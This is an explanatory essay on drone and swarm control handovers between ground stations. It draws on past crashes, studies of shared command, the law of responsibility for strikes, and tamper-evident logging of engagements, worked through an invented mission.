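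The console made the problem hard to diagnose quickly. The warning appeared on a crowded screen that didn't rank faults by urgency, and every fault set off the same tone. The technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had failed. The pilot's main display showed no engine data, because camera operators don't normally need any. The pilot could see the aircraft was losing height but not why, and wrongly suspected that the second console had frozen too.

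The crew then switched off the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to follow its lost-link routine by climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course until they restored contact. That routine needed a working engine, so the aircraft kept sinking. It had also already shut down its satellite link to save battery power. The pilot's former instructor, whom the pilot had phoned, arrived shortly afterwards and saw that the controls were in the wrong position, but by then the aircraft had dropped below the station's line of sight. It hit a rocky slope at about 03:50, less than 100 yards from a house, but nobody was hurt.

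### A pilot's mistake or a bad lever?

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot had not used the checklist when switching consoles, and no flight instructor was in the control station, although CBP required one whenever this pilot flew. It also listed contributing factors: repeated, unresolved console lockups, inadequate maintenance procedures at the manufacturer, and CBP's inadequate oversight of the programme. There had been 16 lockups since the previous December, according to the station's log.

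The pilot had flown the older Predator A, whose consoles have no condition lever to match, for 519 hours and the Predator B for only 27. The pilot had also missed five training events, including the ground and air handover procedures.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues put more of the blame on the design and the organisations involved. They argue that people will make mistakes however well they are trained, so the software should have warned the pilot and refused the transfer until the controls matched.

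In July 2004, the US Coast Guard was testing an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B from the same manufacturer, when one console malfunctioned. The crew switched to the other console, but a fuel control there was apparently out of position, and the engine stopped. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described this shutdown 16 months before the Nogales crash. Relying on crews to match the controls on the two consoles had failed twice in less than two years.

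The NTSB sent CBP 17 recommendations. The one that bears most directly on handover was to make General Atomics modify the system so that engines could not be shut down inadvertently. The NTSB left the method open. After the crash, someone had proposed blocking a transfer whenever the levers disagreed, but by October 2007 CBP and General Atomics had not released the details that investigators needed to judge the change. Other recommendations would help a crew recover from a bad transfer:

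- Give engine failures and console lockups clear warnings, ranked by urgency.
- Provide a way to restart the engine that doesn't depend on line of sight.
- Make sure that pilots are proficient in emergency procedures.
- Keep a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, readily available.

Blocking the transfer is also risky. The pilot at Nogales was trying to leave a frozen console, and software that waits for a frozen console to report its lever positions might never allow the switch. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, suggests automatically copying the settings from the old station to the new one, either directly or through the aircraft's data link. If the aircraft stored the settings, this could work even when the old console had failed completely.

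### Settings that don't match

The military records that Williams reviewed in 2004 cover more than 300 accidents, many of them described in a single sentence. Only a few clearly involve a handover. The records can't be used to estimate how risky a handover is, because nobody counted the handovers that went well. They also concern single aircraft or, in one case, a pair, so any conclusion about swarms is an inference.

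One of the 12 Predator accidents in the review happened while a crew was passing the aircraft from one ground station to another. The crew did not complete all the checklist steps in the proper order, which turned off both the engine and the stability system, and the aircraft dived and crashed. The accident resembles the one at Nogales, but Williams blames the order of the steps and does not mention mismatched settings. Software that only compared the two stations' settings, without also enforcing the order of the steps, might not have prevented it.

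One remote pilot described a clearer case of mismatched settings, in which control passed between two stations during ground checks. The first station had the engine idling and the parking brake on. The second had the brake off and the power at 80%, so when it took control, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped over the blocks at its wheels. The pilot was one of 23 experienced remote pilots whom Hobbs, Cardoza and Null asked to recall hazards and errors for *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, and Hobbs quotes the account in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*.

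Swarm operators rarely use throttles and fuel levers, so this exact mistake is less likely with a swarm. But two stations may still have different settings for a drone's height limits, its home position or what it should do when it loses contact. In the invented mission, suppose station B enters the settings for each of the 12 drones separately, with a 1% chance of an error each time. The chance that at least one drone gets a wrong setting is then about 11%. If B sends one set of settings to the whole subgroup, the chance of an error falls to 1%, but an error would affect all 12 drones.

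The average number of drones with wrong settings is the same either way. Losing all 12 at once would usually be worse than losing one, so B could take over a single drone first, check how it behaves and then take the rest. This takes longer, and it wouldn't reveal a wrong failsafe setting, which has no visible effect until the link fails.

### Orders that reach the wrong aircraft

A US Army crew lost a drone because it received a command meant for another one. The first drone, a small surveillance aircraft called a Shadow, was damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged antenna didn't receive it, and the station's software kept the command active while it waited for an acknowledgement. When the same station took control of another Shadow that was coming in to land, the command went to that aircraft. Its engine stopped and it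 crashed.

Williams classifies the accident as both a procedural error and a display problem. The crew had not completed the checklist before taking over the second aircraft, and the station did not clearly show that the command was still pending. The software seems at least as much to blame, because a command held until an aircraft acknowledges it should stay tied to that aircraft.

A confirmation step would not have helped the Shadow crew, because they meant to send their command and would have confirmed it. Hobbs notes that the first loss of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, occurred when someone sent a flight termination message by mistake. Hobbs and a colleague recommend requiring two different actions to end a flight, which protects against sending the command accidentally.

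A swarm probably makes this kind of failure more likely, because operators give orders to groups whose membership changes. Suppose station A orders "the western group" to land, and two drones in the group miss the order. Before A's software repeats it, those two leave the group and two others join. If the software sends the repeat to the group's current members, the two that joined will land instead of the two that missed the order.

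To prevent this, the software could lock the list of drones when the operator gives the order, and cancel or pass on any pending orders when a drone changes hands. Cancelling all of them would be dangerous too, since a pending order might stop an attack. The new operator should at least see the pending orders before accepting the drone.

### What the next operator isn't told

The briefing at Nogales did take place, but a briefing can leave out a problem that nobody has noticed. The pilot who set up the flight programmed a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet. The aircraft later moved to an area that needed a higher value, but the setting stayed the same through at least three changes of pilot. The incorrect setting did not cause the engine to stop, but the NTSB found that a correct one would have improved the chances of regaining contact during a lost link.

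On another flight, a handover exposed the same sort of mistake. A pilot Hobbs quotes described an outdated lost-link route that would have sent the aircraft into terrain. The next crew noticed it while taking over. One advantage of a handover is that the new crew can catch mistakes the previous crew missed, provided it has time to look.

An Army Hunter crashed after a handover because its new pilot didn't know that the autopilot was off. Williams reports that a maintenance worker had switched it off and forgotten to restore it. The pilot beside the runway took off by hand and didn't need it. The pilot inside the control station, who normally relied on it, then took over and didn't notice that the aircraft was descending. The first pilot didn't know about the fault, so couldn't have mentioned it in a briefing, and the station's display didn't show whether the autopilot was on.

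Preparing for a handover can also distract the pilot who still has control. NASA's Helios, a solar-powered flying wing, broke up in turbulence in June 2003. About ten minutes earlier, its pilot was becoming overloaded with several tasks, including the coming handover.

A pilot who controls several aircraft has more to explain at a handover and less time to explain it. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff report on a study in which NASA asked 13 experts how such handovers should work. The experts were three airline-qualified commercial pilots, three remote pilots, a dispatcher and six air traffic controllers. Over eight days in May 2022, they discussed 25 scenarios in which one pilot controlled several large aircraft. Only two of the scenarios were about handovers, but the subject came up in nearly all 25.

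When a pilot had too much to do, the participants generally preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over a normal one, which takes less explaining. In busy airspace, though, they thought it might be safer to keep a normal aircraft about to land and hand over a troubled one still cruising. For planned handovers, they wanted the new pilot to watch before taking control. They also suggested running notes on each flight and checklists that software fills in and the pilot verifies.

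These are informed opinions, since nobody in the study flew or handed over an aircraft. The advice to keep the troubled aircraft makes sense when the aircraft fly independently, but it's harder to apply to a swarm. If station A hands over 11 drones and keeps a damaged one that still coordinates with them, station B needs to know about the damage anyway.

Crews are probably more likely to skimp on the briefing when they hand over a swarm. At one minute per drone, briefing the incoming operator on 12 drones would take 12 minutes, or 40% of a 30-minute flight. Most crews would describe the group and mention only the exceptions, which works if they know the exceptions. The software can report a drone's battery level and autopilot status more reliably than a tired operator, so the operators could use their time to discuss information the software doesn't have.

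The new operator may also have other drones to watch. In a presentation on how one pilot controlling several aircraft might avoid collisions, Sadler and Brandt cite earlier research in which controlling several aircraft considerably increased workload and reduced awareness of the situation. A briefing adequate for an idle operator may not be enough for one who is already watching 12 drones.

### Who has control?

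People may also disagree about who is in charge, even when the equipment is working. One remote pilot told Hobbs and colleagues that command is clear in a crewed aircraft, but that several people feel responsible for a remotely piloted one, and many of them run to the control station when something goes wrong. Williams found that other people overriding the pilot's authority was a factor in one of the 15 Hunter accidents that involved human factors, and in two of the five such Shadow accidents. Williams doesn't say whether any of these accidents happened during a handover.

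The equipment can add to the uncertainty. Hobbs reports that in some systems the old station disconnects before the new one connects, so nobody can send commands in between. The FAA said in 2013 that it would not accept this for future flights in civil airspace. The Altair's switch in 2004 took so long that the aircraft entered its lost-link mode before the second console came online. In a separate Hunter accident, a wrong start-up sequence caused a backup station to interfere with the data link.

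Operators are probably more likely to be unsure who has control when they hand over a swarm, because some drones can transfer while others don't. Saying "you have drones 13 to 24" and waiting for each drone to confirm would be slower but safer than saying "you have the swarm". Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024), in *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams*, developed displays for teams in different places that share vehicles, including one for requesting control and an expanded status display for each vehicle.

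A display that shows who can steer a drone doesn't establish who is responsible for it. The NASA participants agreed on much about how to hand over an aircraft, but not on when legal responsibility should pass to the new pilot.

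## Who is responsible for an engagement, and how can it be traced?

Responsibility is harder to settle for an armed swarm than for the aircraft that the NASA participants discussed, because the person controlling a drone may be only one of several people involved in a strike. In the invented mission, suppose station A's sensor operator identifies a truck as an ammunition carrier, and the commander approves an attack on it. Control of 12 drones then passes to station B, and one of them destroys the truck, which was actually carrying a family.

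Three people contributed to those deaths, and they can be responsible in different ways. Legal responsibility means that a court could convict someone, or that a state owes reparation. Responsibility for a command means answering to superiors for what a unit does, and it can end a career without a trial. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, whether or not any court or superior acts.

### When one person's act is a crime

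Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, and a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. If all three people believed the truck was carrying ammunition, none of them committed that crime, even if they were careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for a similar offence, so the threshold varies between courts. National military law can go further; US service members, for example, can be punished for neglecting their duties.

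The answer changes if one of the three knew about the family:

- If the sensor operator knew and lied, that operator used two innocent people to commit a crime.
- If the commander knew and approved the attack anyway, the commander is liable for ordering it.
- If B's operator saw children climb into the truck and still released the weapon, B's operator is liable. The commander's approval is no defence, because an order to kill children in plain view is manifestly unlawful.

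B's liability is less certain if the software completes the strike and B's operator fails to stop it. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, so a prosecutor would have to show that the operator had a duty to act and that neglecting it was criminal. The design of the control station therefore affects the case. If the operator has to press a button to prevent an attack, rather than to launch one, an operator who lets the attack proceed may not have committed any act.

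Criminal courts also don't add together what different people knew. A's sensor operator might see a woman get into the truck, the commander might know about a wedding in the next village, and B's operator might see the truck heading there. Together they would know enough to call off the strike, but perhaps none of them would alone.

The law on how to conduct attacks is less tied to roles. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also requires an attack to stop once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, without naming who has to stop it. The natural reading is that anyone able to stop the attack must do so, which includes B's operator. (The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.)

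### When a commander answers for someone else's crime

Lawyers use "command responsibility" for a narrower doctrine, under which a commander can be guilty of a crime that subordinates committed. The Rome Statute sets these conditions for military commanders:

1. The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. The commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances.
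3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it.
4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those people properly.

The relevant control here is over people, not drones. The commander who approved the attack may have no power to discipline B's operator, who belongs to a forward unit with its own superior. That superior can discipline the operator but may not know about the approval. After a handover, the commander who knows about a strike may therefore not be the one with a duty to supervise the operator who carries it out.

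The doctrine of command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. If B's operator made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Nor can the software have committed one, because it is not a subordinate capable of crime. The commander may still be directly liable, for example for knowingly sending out drones that couldn't tell a truck carrying soldiers from one carrying children.

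### State responsibility

States are responsible for everything their armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders. A family's government has to prove only that the strike broke international law and that the attacking state's forces carried it out, not which of the three people was at fault. If A and B belong to the same country, the handover doesn't change which state is responsible.

It matters more when A and B belong to different countries. The UN's International Law Commission set out the generally accepted rules in 2001. If one state places its soldiers at another's disposal and they act under the second state's authority, their conduct counts as the second state's. If both states keep authority over their own people, each is responsible for its own part, and both can be responsible for the same wrongful act. Allies who plan to pass armed drones to one another should therefore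 agree in writing whose authority each operator acts under. In the Salisbury Plain trial, each army seems to have kept its own drones, so the question of whose authority applied hardly arose.

### What the US directive and the UN talks require

US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define an appropriate level, so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, which covers all three people in the truck example. But the directive doesn't divide the checks among them, so each could argue that appropriate care meant relying on the other two.

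A UN group of governmental experts adopted the most recent international text, a report under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that validates it and the weapon that strikes may change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon system. A handover of drones in a swarm would be one such change.

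Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record what the text means by a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, it is a group chosen by the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system picks the objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous. A system ordered to attack whatever its software recognises as a truck inside an area would also count as autonomous. The chair's wording allows planners, decision-makers or operators to choose the group, but doesn't specify which of them must do so when they are different people.

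A draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states ensure individual accountability by operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and keep effective internal procedures for investigating incidents. It did not mention handovers or commanders who share a weapon. The adopted report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

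The final text dropped a traceability requirement that sounds relevant to tracing a strike. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep a paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Mexico and Peru spoke in favour of traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that all four terms disappeared, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

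According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the British delegate argued that "traceable" generally doesn't refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. In the British account, the term refers to reconstructing how an AI system was built, what data it used and how it reached its output. A swarm could fully meet that standard and still leave no record of who approved a strike.

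States disagree about whether they need new rules. According to ThePrint, the chair told Reuters that some consider existing law sufficient, while others want rules to close supposed gaps in accountability. Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that its references to human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

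By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. But the convention works by consensus, and at the November review conference Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or legal status, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The convention's 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, a force that wants rules for responsibility within a shared swarm has to write its own.

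### Do many hands leave nobody responsible?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was writing about governments, but his description also fits the truck strike. The sensor operator only suggested a target, the commander only approved what the sensor operator had described, and B's operator only held a drone whose strike someone else had already approved.

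Shared command can also make each person less careful. Suppose three people check a target, and each independently has an 80% chance of noticing a civilian. All three miss the civilian only 0.8% of the time. Without doing anything outrageous, each might rely on the other two, so that each person's chance of noticing falls to 40%. All three would then miss the civilian 21.6% of the time, slightly worse than the 20% for one careful person working alone.

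Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. On this view, B's operator can't fairly be blamed for a strike if they had the unfamiliar drone for only a few seconds beforehand.

The reply is that armies have always divided the work of killing and handle it by giving each person a duty. Marcus Schulzke, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons can be distributed among the people involved, with commanders answering for how they use the weapons. In the truck example, the sensor operator would have to report doubts as well as the target. The commander would have to check the evidence and set limits, and B's operator would have to confirm that those limits still held. The officer who divided the work would answer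 for whether the division was workable. Thompson also thought that officials could be personally responsible even when many people were involved.

Clear duties make it hard for anyone to use the excuse that "someone else was checking", since each person has a check that nobody else is supposed to perform. They don't help much if all three do their jobs reasonably and the family still dies. Some would call that a tragic accident with nobody to blame, while others think someone must always answer for a death caused by a weapon. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove individual fault.

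An honest mistake by a lone pilot can leave the same gap, though, so shared command doesn't create it. Shared command mostly adds a problem of evidence. If one of three operators ignores a child on the screen, all three can claim that the child was on someone else's screen, a defense that a lone pilot doesn't have. Without a good record, it may be impossible to tell who is right.

### How giving and relaying orders affects people

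Clear duties work only if people feel bound by them. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues have studied how orders affect the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action. In their 2016 paper *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, participants could earn five pence each time they took money from another person or gave that person a painful electric shock. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do.

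Each key press produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they feel they caused the result, so the estimates indirectly measure their sense of agency. When participants acted under orders, their estimates were tens of milliseconds longer and their brains responded more weakly to the tone.

People who give orders don't seem to gain the sense of agency that people who follow them lose. In 2018, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard found that commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they told someone else to deliver a shock than when they delivered it themselves. In 2022, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, by Caspar and different colleagues, compared commanders with people who only relayed orders. In the first of its two experiments, brain regions linked to empathy were less active in both roles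 than when participants delivered the shock themselves. In the second, the sense of agency didn't differ between commanding and relaying, whether a person or a robot carried out the order.

That is a concern for a shared swarm, in which the commander gives approval, someone relays it and the software carries it out. But the experiments had no handover or shared screen, and finding no difference between two roles doesn't prove that the roles feel the same. The measure is also disputed. In 2019 Suzuki and colleagues found that perceived time shortened similarly when people saw a virtual hand press a button without acting themselves, which suggests that the effect may come from seeing a cause and its result rather than from agency.

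Training may strengthen people's sense of agency. A 2020 study by Caspar and colleagues found a weaker sense of agency in privates than in senior officer cadets, who prepare to take responsibility for others. But people may also differ in ways that led them to become privates or officers, so training may not explain the whole difference. These results don't change anyone's legal responsibility, because feeling less responsible is not a defence.

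### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how these problems can combine when many people watch one target. The drones were not a swarm, but US forces reportedly used up to six MQ-9 Reapers, each with its own crew, to follow a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. They believed the driver was about to attack Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members three days earlier. One missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

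The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people for the military's review, including 22 who had taken part directly in the strike. He found no violation of the law, including the law of war. The review attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to fit new information to an existing belief. People who already thought the driver was a bomber saw explosives where there were probably water containers.

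The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. Said explained that the child was easy to miss in real time but visible to someone who knew to look. More cameras did not help because the crews shared the same mistaken belief about the car. CNN later reported that the CIA had warned of civilians, possibly children, after the missile had been launched. A warning passed between organisations can arrive too late even if everyone relays it promptly.

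Said recommended giving someone in the strike cell, the team that runs such attacks, the job of challenging its assumptions. Said also recommended sharing information about the whole situation more widely and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike. Like the finding about communication, these recommendations concern the group and its procedures.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, publicly accepted full responsibility. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendations of two senior commanders, neither of whom proposed punishing anyone, and nobody faced a criminal or disciplinary penalty. It is still reasonable to think that someone in the chain was morally at fault.

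Investigators can sometimes tie specific failures to specific people even when several people had separate roles in an attack. In October 2015 a crewed US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a different building, a US ground commander authorised it, and the aircrew misidentified the target. The US military disciplined 16 people, none through a criminal court, after finding that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

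### What a usable record contains

An investigator needs to reconstruct what each person could do, and what each knew, at the moment when it mattered. For a shared swarm, a usable record would include at least:

- who held each of the four powers over each drone (flying, sensors, engagement authority and command of the mission), with names and the times at which each person's power began and ended
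- the picture each person had on the screen, how old it was, and any labels that the software had added
- what the commander approved, including the target, the drone, the area, the expiry time and any conditions
- the evidence behind the approval, and any doubts that someone raised
- whether the receiving operator accepted the drones and, as a separate decision, the pending strike
- every stop, refusal and failed message

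Accepting the strikes separately from the drones matters because B's operator might have to take the drones at once, for instance if station A is under attack. If accepting the drones also meant accepting their strikes, the operator would have to either leave the drones without a controller or accept an attack without reviewing it.

NATO's STANAG 4586 provides part of the record needed to trace an engagement. Its messages identify the sending station and the drone. They can also show which station requested control, and when it did so if the optional time stamps are present and the clocks are right. The station's identity doesn't establish who was operating it, because two people may share a console and the identity stays the same when the shift changes. The messages also don't show what an operator was looking at or why the commander approved an attack. A commander who approves it by voice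 and operates no station may not appear in them at all.

Video takes up most of the storage. At 2 megabits per second, a 30-minute flight produces 450 megabytes per drone, or 5.4 gigabytes for 12 drones. Each drone could store its own video, but an attack drone destroys its storage when it strikes. To preserve a record with less data, the drone could send the station a still image of about 100 kilobytes every five seconds during an attack, and the station could keep whatever its operators displayed. Even then, the record would not show whether anyone noticed what was on the screen.

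### A log for the invented mission

Here is a short log of the truck attack with a new ending, in which B looks before the drone strikes. Control period 6 belongs to A and period 7 to B.

| Time | Person | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | A's sensor operator | Marks a truck beside a barn as an ammunition carrier, from drone 17's video. Notes: "Can't see inside the cab." |
| 14:03:40 | Commander | Approves strike 31 after viewing an image from 14:03:05. Drone 17 only, this truck only, within 50 metres of the barn, until 14:15, no civilians in view. |
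| 14:06:00 | A's route operator | Offers drones 13 to 24 to B, with strike 31 pending. |
| 14:06:20 | B's operator | Accepts the drones. All 12 confirm period 7. Strike 31 not yet accepted. |
| 14:07:05 | B's operator | Sees two people walk up to the truck. Marks them as possible civilians. |
| 14:07:15 | B's operator | Refuses strike 31 and sends the commander the image. |
| 14:08:00 | Commander | Cancels strike 31. Drone 17 confirms. |

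The commander's picture was 35 seconds old at the time of the approval and exactly four minutes old when the two people appeared. If drone 17 had struck at 14:07:10, the log would show that B's operator had already seen them but the commander had not, and that A's operator had recorded a doubt about the cab. An investigator could then start by asking whether the commander saw that note, which would be better than starting from three people's memories.

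### Does an approval survive a handover?

The drones in the log held strike 31 until B accepted it. A force could choose a different rule, and the choice affects the risk to civilians and who is responsible for a mistake.

If approvals carry over automatically, drone 17 may attack as soon as B takes control. This avoids delay when troops are under fire. But in the log, B's operator did not notice the two people until 45 seconds after the handover. The commander's condition that no civilians be in view protects civilians only if someone is watching. An operator who looks at 12 video feeds in turn, for five seconds each, leaves every feed unwatched for 55 seconds at a time. After a bad strike, the commander could say that B was supposed to check for civilians, and B's operator could say that the commander already had.

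If every approval lapses at the handover, B has to request each one again. This leaves no doubt about who approved what and makes the commander look at a current picture, but it is slow. Suppose a full approval takes five minutes. A new approval for strike 31 would still fit before 14:15, but approvals for six pending strikes would take 30 minutes, the entire flight time of a small drone. Operators might respond by avoiding necessary handovers or by rushing strikes just before a handover.

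The third rule applies the precaution suggested for the loss of station A to every handover. The approval stays on hold until B's operator describes the current scene and the commander reconfirms it, so that both people have made a recent decision about the same scene. The earlier work on identifying the target still counts, so this step might take 30 seconds for each strike, or three minutes for six.

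Reconfirmation seems the best default, but it can become a formality. A commander who has approved a strike on a truck once will probably approve it again, and B's operator may see the truck as an ammunition carrier because of A's label. Investigators found this bias in Kabul. One remedy would be to show B's operator the video before A's label and ask them to describe the truck and everyone near it. This would take a few seconds, and nobody appears to have tested it with a swarm.

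Some strikes need a different rule. For an ammunition depot in an empty field, the commander could state in the original approval that the approval remains valid after a handover. There may be no time to reconfirm approvals for defence against incoming missiles, so these would have to carry over within narrow limits. A drone already in its final dive should stay with A until impact, because B can't assess the scene in the seconds that remain. If engagement authority passes to a new commander along with the drones, the new commander should approve the strike personally rather than reconfirm someone else's judgment.

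No rule allows B's operator to ignore the two people. The law requires stopping an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, even if the approval is still valid.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is useful only if investigators can trust that nobody has changed it. A common way to detect changes is to use a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from data. Changing even one letter of an entry changes its hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous entry, which links the log into a chain.

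Suppose someone at B later changes the 14:07:05 entry from "two people" to "nobody". Its hash changes and no longer matches the one in the 14:07:15 entry. To hide this, the person has to recompute the hash in every later entry. That is easy for someone who holds the only copy of the log, so the stations need to send their latest hash somewhere else, such as the commander's headquarters. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so 12 drones each sending one every ten seconds would use under 40 bytes per second, which even a poor link can usually carry. Digital signatures can also show which key approved an entry.

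These methods protect an entry only after someone has written it. If B's operator types "nobody" at 14:07:05 while looking at two people, the chain preserves the false entry. It also can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. If an operator leaves a console logged in, someone else can sign under that operator's name, and an enemy who captures a station may get its key. If the link fails and the drone then explodes, its last entries are lost, and investigators would see that the log stops but not what the drone did next.

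The log can also lead people to put too much blame on the last person in the chain. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. B's operator could be blamed this way after clicking "accept" with ten seconds to look at the picture. Recording how long the operator had, how many other drones needed attention and what the screen showed would make such cases easier to recognise.

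Finally, a log that only the attacking force can read does little to help victims. Three days after the Kabul strike, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The military had its own video, but the Pentagon did not admit the mistake until 17 September, a week after a New York Times investigation used security-camera footage and interviews to show that the driver had been going about his work. For a swarm shared by several units or countries, an independent investigator would need the right to obtain every station's log, including those from stations that had already handed over their drones.
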